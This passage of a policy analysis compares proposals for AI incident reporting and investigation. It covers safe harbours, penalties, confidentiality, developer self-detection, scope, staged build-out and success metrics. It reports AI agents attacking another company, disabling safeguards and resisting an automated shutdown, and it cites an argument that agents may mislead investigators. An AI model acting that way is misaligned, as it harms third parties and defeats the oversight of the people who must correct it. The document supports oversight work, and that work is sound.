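In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's RAISE Act written for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) object to basing the duty to report incidents on model size. They want reporting to cover the whole supply chain and to depend on how autonomously an AI system acts, where people use it and what tools it has. They also want common standards for incident reports and the analysis that follows, cheaper ways to report, and strict rules on conflicts of interest.

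Other proposals focus on investigation. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts have called for a new federal investigative agency. Senator Edward Markey's bill would create a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board could subpoena evidence, would have to publish its findings and would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses.

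The ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced in the House on 18 November, would instead put a board inside CISA, the federal cyber-defence agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that this board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would not assign civil or criminal liability. Placing the board inside CISA could give it experienced colleagues sooner, but would make it awkward to investigate cases in which CISA's own advice had failed.

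Three familiar cases show how differently these proposals define the problem. The entries below are judgements based on published summaries, and the final wording of any law could change them.

| Proposal | OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | False tip to Philadelphia police | Agent that cancels hospital appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Yes | Probably | Doubtful, unless a frontier developer is responsible |
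| Ortega | Only if the model was already public | No | No |
| Matias and Zhang | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Markey's board | Possibly | Unlikely | No |
| ROOT CAUSE Act board | If its members vote to investigate | Unlikely | No |

The investigation bills focus on major cybersecurity incidents, so they would mostly leave out harm that agents cause while using permissions their operators gave them.

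### Safe harbour or penalties?

A developer that discovers its own failure may lose customers and face lawsuits if it reports it. Suppose reporting costs the company *D*, and there is a chance *d* that someone else would reveal a concealed incident, which would bring the same loss plus a penalty *P*. A company that cared only about money would report if

*P > D × (1 − d) / d*

If reporting an incident costs a company $20 million, and hiding it carries a 10% chance of exposure, which would bring the same cost plus a penalty, the penalty has to exceed $180 million to make reporting cheaper on average. California's maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If a safe harbour reduced the cost of reporting to $2 million, the necessary penalty would fall to $18 million. If better outside detection also raised the chance of exposure to 50%, a penalty of just over $2 million would be enough.

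Safe harbours and penalties each make the other more effective in this calculation, though they are often presented as alternatives. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes liability safe harbours to overcome developers' reluctance. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in instalments as long as they participate in good faith.

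A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would expose developers to criminal and civil liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The objection to a safe harbour is that a company able to erase its liability by filing an incident report would have less reason to prevent the next incident, and its victims would bear the losses.

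A narrow safe harbour avoids most of that problem. Like the FAA's, it could reduce the regulator's penalty when a company promptly reports an unintentional failure, while leaving victims free to claim compensation. It could also exclude companies that had ignored an earlier warning. Without some protection, the Hawley–Murphy bill could discourage near-miss reports, because each report would help prove that the developer knew what its agent could do. Congress could bar prosecutors from using the report itself but let them obtain the underlying logs, much as courts distinguish the NTSB's conclusions from its factual records.

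Bommasani and colleagues recommend a different kind of safe harbour to protect third-party evaluators, who might otherwise face legal trouble for testing a company's model and publishing what they find.

### Mandatory or voluntary reports?

Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national reporting hub, probably at NIST, partly to give whistleblowers and laboratories somewhere to report problems. Voluntary channels can open quickly and accept problems that fit no legal definition. But a typical voluntary scheme for drug reactions missed 94% of the cases that researchers found by searching, and an AI company has more to lose from reporting an incident than a doctor does from reporting a drug reaction.

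Mandatory reporting now has some industry support. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked Congress for national rules that include incident reporting. The practical objection is that the institution could receive more reports than it can assess, particularly if the duty covers near misses, as GovAI recommends. OpenAI and Anthropic alone were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of cases. Ten analysts who each handled ten reports a day would need 300 working days to assess 30,000.

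Developers could report most near misses as quarterly totals, together with the number of agent runs, and describe one individually only if an agent affected an outside system or disabled a safeguard. Officials could then see whether the near-miss rate was rising without reading every case. Everyone else could still report voluntarily. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws a similar conclusion from other sectors and proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. In aviation, operators must already notify the NTSB of accidents, while ASRS takes voluntary reports of lesser problems.

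In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examines nine safety-critical industries, Wei and Heim also distinguish reporting systems run by regulators from those run by other agencies. The regulator needs mandatory reports to enforce the law, but voluntary reports should go to a body that cannot punish the sender, as pilots' reports go to NASA.

### Public or confidential records?

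Confidentiality encourages candour, but it can leave other operators and the public uninformed. Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its account of the Hugging Face attack, and most incident accounts in Manifold's ledger omit the full cause or the exact model. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes the Future Society's campaign for a national incident database, which several research and policy groups support.

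Removing names also protects AI developers less than it protects pilots. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would create a top tier of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that about five companies would qualify. An anonymous account of an agent that attacked another company in July would be easy to trace in such a small group. Real anonymity would require removing the date, the model and the target, details that other operators need.

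It would make sense for the institution to decide who sees each kind of record and when. It could send technical details to other operators immediately and in confidence, so that they could search their own logs. Serious incidents would get a public report once the developer had fixed the flaw and told the victims, with a fixed limit on the delay. Near misses could stay confidential, apart from totals and lessons. A few embarrassing near misses would never become public, but without confidentiality, developers might not report them at all.

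### Should developers detect their own incidents?

Developers hold the transcripts and know their tests, so they will usually have the first chance to recognise a failure, and they can stop an agent immediately. But they also have a reason not to look for failures. Ten members of the House cited the week OpenAI took to recognise the Hugging Face attack and said Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that critics see a conflict of interest when companies investigate their own breaches.

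An independent body could not read every transcript, and copying them all to a government computer would create an attractive target for thieves. It might also have little understanding of each company's tests. An outside auditor could instead check whether the developer is actually looking for failures by reading a random sample of transcripts, rerunning the developer's searches, and planting staged failures to see whether staff notice them.

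These checks still depend on access to accurate logs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models while people are using them. The technology behind 15 of them is already in commercial use, but the favourable ratings assume that the organisation running the model cooperates. None would be adequate against a highly capable state determined to evade it. An institution that relies on developers' logs could catch neglect and ordinary mistakes much more reliably than deliberate concealment.

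Agents may also mislead the people investigating them. Matias and Zhang argue that training by trial and reward gives models an incentive to do so, and that scientists lack reliable methods to prevent it. Reports from affected outsiders help because neither the agent nor its developer controls them. For example, Hugging Face's records revealed the intrusion before OpenAI had understood its own logs.

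### Frontier developers only, or everyone?

Ortega limits the proposed duties to frontier developers to minimize the burden on companies whose systems pose little threat to national security. A new institution can also supervise a short list of large companies more easily. The Hugging Face attack, the Claude breaches and the Gemini incidents all involved frontier developers.

However, the amount of computation used to train a model is becoming a poorer guide to its danger. Ansari describes a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in one design but perhaps only 10<sup>24</sup> in another that works longer on each answer. The second model would fall below both the American and European thresholds. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may never see what users do with it. Matias and Zhang cite a demonstration at the University of Toronto in which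 publicly available models running on local computers powered a self-spreading program that adapted to each device.

The duty to report AI incidents could depend on what an agent has permission to do. A hospital whose agent can change patients' appointments would keep logs, name a contact and report serious failures, whether the model came from a large developer or a small one. A shop whose chatbot only answers questions about opening hours would have none of these duties, though anyone could still report a problem with it. Requiring everyone to report would bring small firms under rules designed for large ones and overwhelm officials with trivial cases.

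Existing regulators could handle many of these cases. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a reporting system can direct problems to agencies that already have authority over them, and reveal where no agency has authority. The hospital would send its report to the health regulator, which understands missed treatment, and a central AI body would receive a copy to compare with reports from other sectors. States could also investigate incidents. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a guide by the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme, that proposes a standard investigation process for Utah.

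### What to build first

Some parts of the institution are cheap, quick to set up and useful against many failures, while others require a better understanding of what is going wrong.

| Stage | What to build | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Log retention, contact points, near-miss reports, drills | No signal needed |
| Within the first year or two | A common log format, shared counts, agent attribution, legal powers for investigators | Work can start before any particular failure is known |
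| After a defined signal | Specialised detectors, larger investigation teams, reporting categories for the new failure | For example, two unrelated operators report the same failure mode, or blocked attempts per million runs double while the checks stay the same |

A contact point can be as simple as an address that a person reads every day, and CERT/CC began with little more than this. It needs to let outsiders reach the developer and let the developer quickly find the right person at an organisation its agent has affected.

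Drills matter because plans often fail in practice. One heading in The Future Society's roundtable report is "Response capacity exists on paper only", and participants at NIST's workshop also asked for exercises built around agent failures. The hospital could tell staff one evening, without warning, to withdraw its scheduling agent's access, then time how long they take to do so, check the next day's bookings and manage them by hand. A developer could rehearse its response to a failed automated shutdown, like the one at OpenAI on 20 September.

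Legal powers belong in the second stage because legislators need time to grant them, and an investigator that had to wait for Congress after a disaster might find that the logs were gone. The institution could start with a small team, since even a bill such as the BRIDGE AI Act, which would pilot the recruitment of outside AI specialists to CISA, may take time to produce experienced staff. Until then, it could call on experts from universities and other companies after checking for conflicts of interest.

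The institution should usually wait to build specialised detectors, but it has to write down in advance which signals would trigger that work and name the person who decides. Otherwise, staff could watch a near-miss count rise for months while they debated whether it had risen enough to start.

### How to tell whether it works

The number of forms an institution receives is easy to report but is a poor measure of whether it finds failures sooner. The 7-1-7 target for disease outbreaks is a better example to follow because it times each step separately. The measures below would do the same for AI, though any one of them could mislead if read alone.

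| Measure | Sign of improvement | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Median detection lag, grouped by the month incidents began | Falls over several years | Recent months look fast until the slow discoveries arrive |
| Share of planted failures that staff recognise within a week | Rises | Staff may learn to spot the plants |
| Near-miss reports per million agent runs | Rises at first, as people begin to trust the system | A later rise may mean that agents have become more dangerous |
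| Time from a report to a warning that reaches other operators | Falls | Hasty warnings may be false alarms |
| Share of alerts that turn out to be real | Rises | Staff can raise it by ignoring doubtful cases |
| Share of recommended fixes that an outsider has confirmed | Rises | Investigators may recommend only easy fixes |

Planted failures are especially useful because the auditor knows how many there were and exactly when each began. If staff recognise 24 of 30, the observed detection rate is 80%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be between about 61% and 92%. Some planted failures should be of kinds that no existing detector describes, or the test will measure only how well staff find what they already expect.

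Comparing two independent sources can also give a rough estimate of how many incidents nobody has found. Suppose log reviews find 60 incidents in a year, outside reports find 40, and 12 appear in both. The outside reports include 12 of the 60 incidents in the logs, or 20%. If they also caught 20% of all incidents, there were about 40 / 0.2 = 200 in total. The two sources together found 88, so about 112 remain unknown. This method assumes that whether an incident appears in one source doesn't affect its chance of appearing in the other. In practice, conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear in both, which makes the estimate too low.
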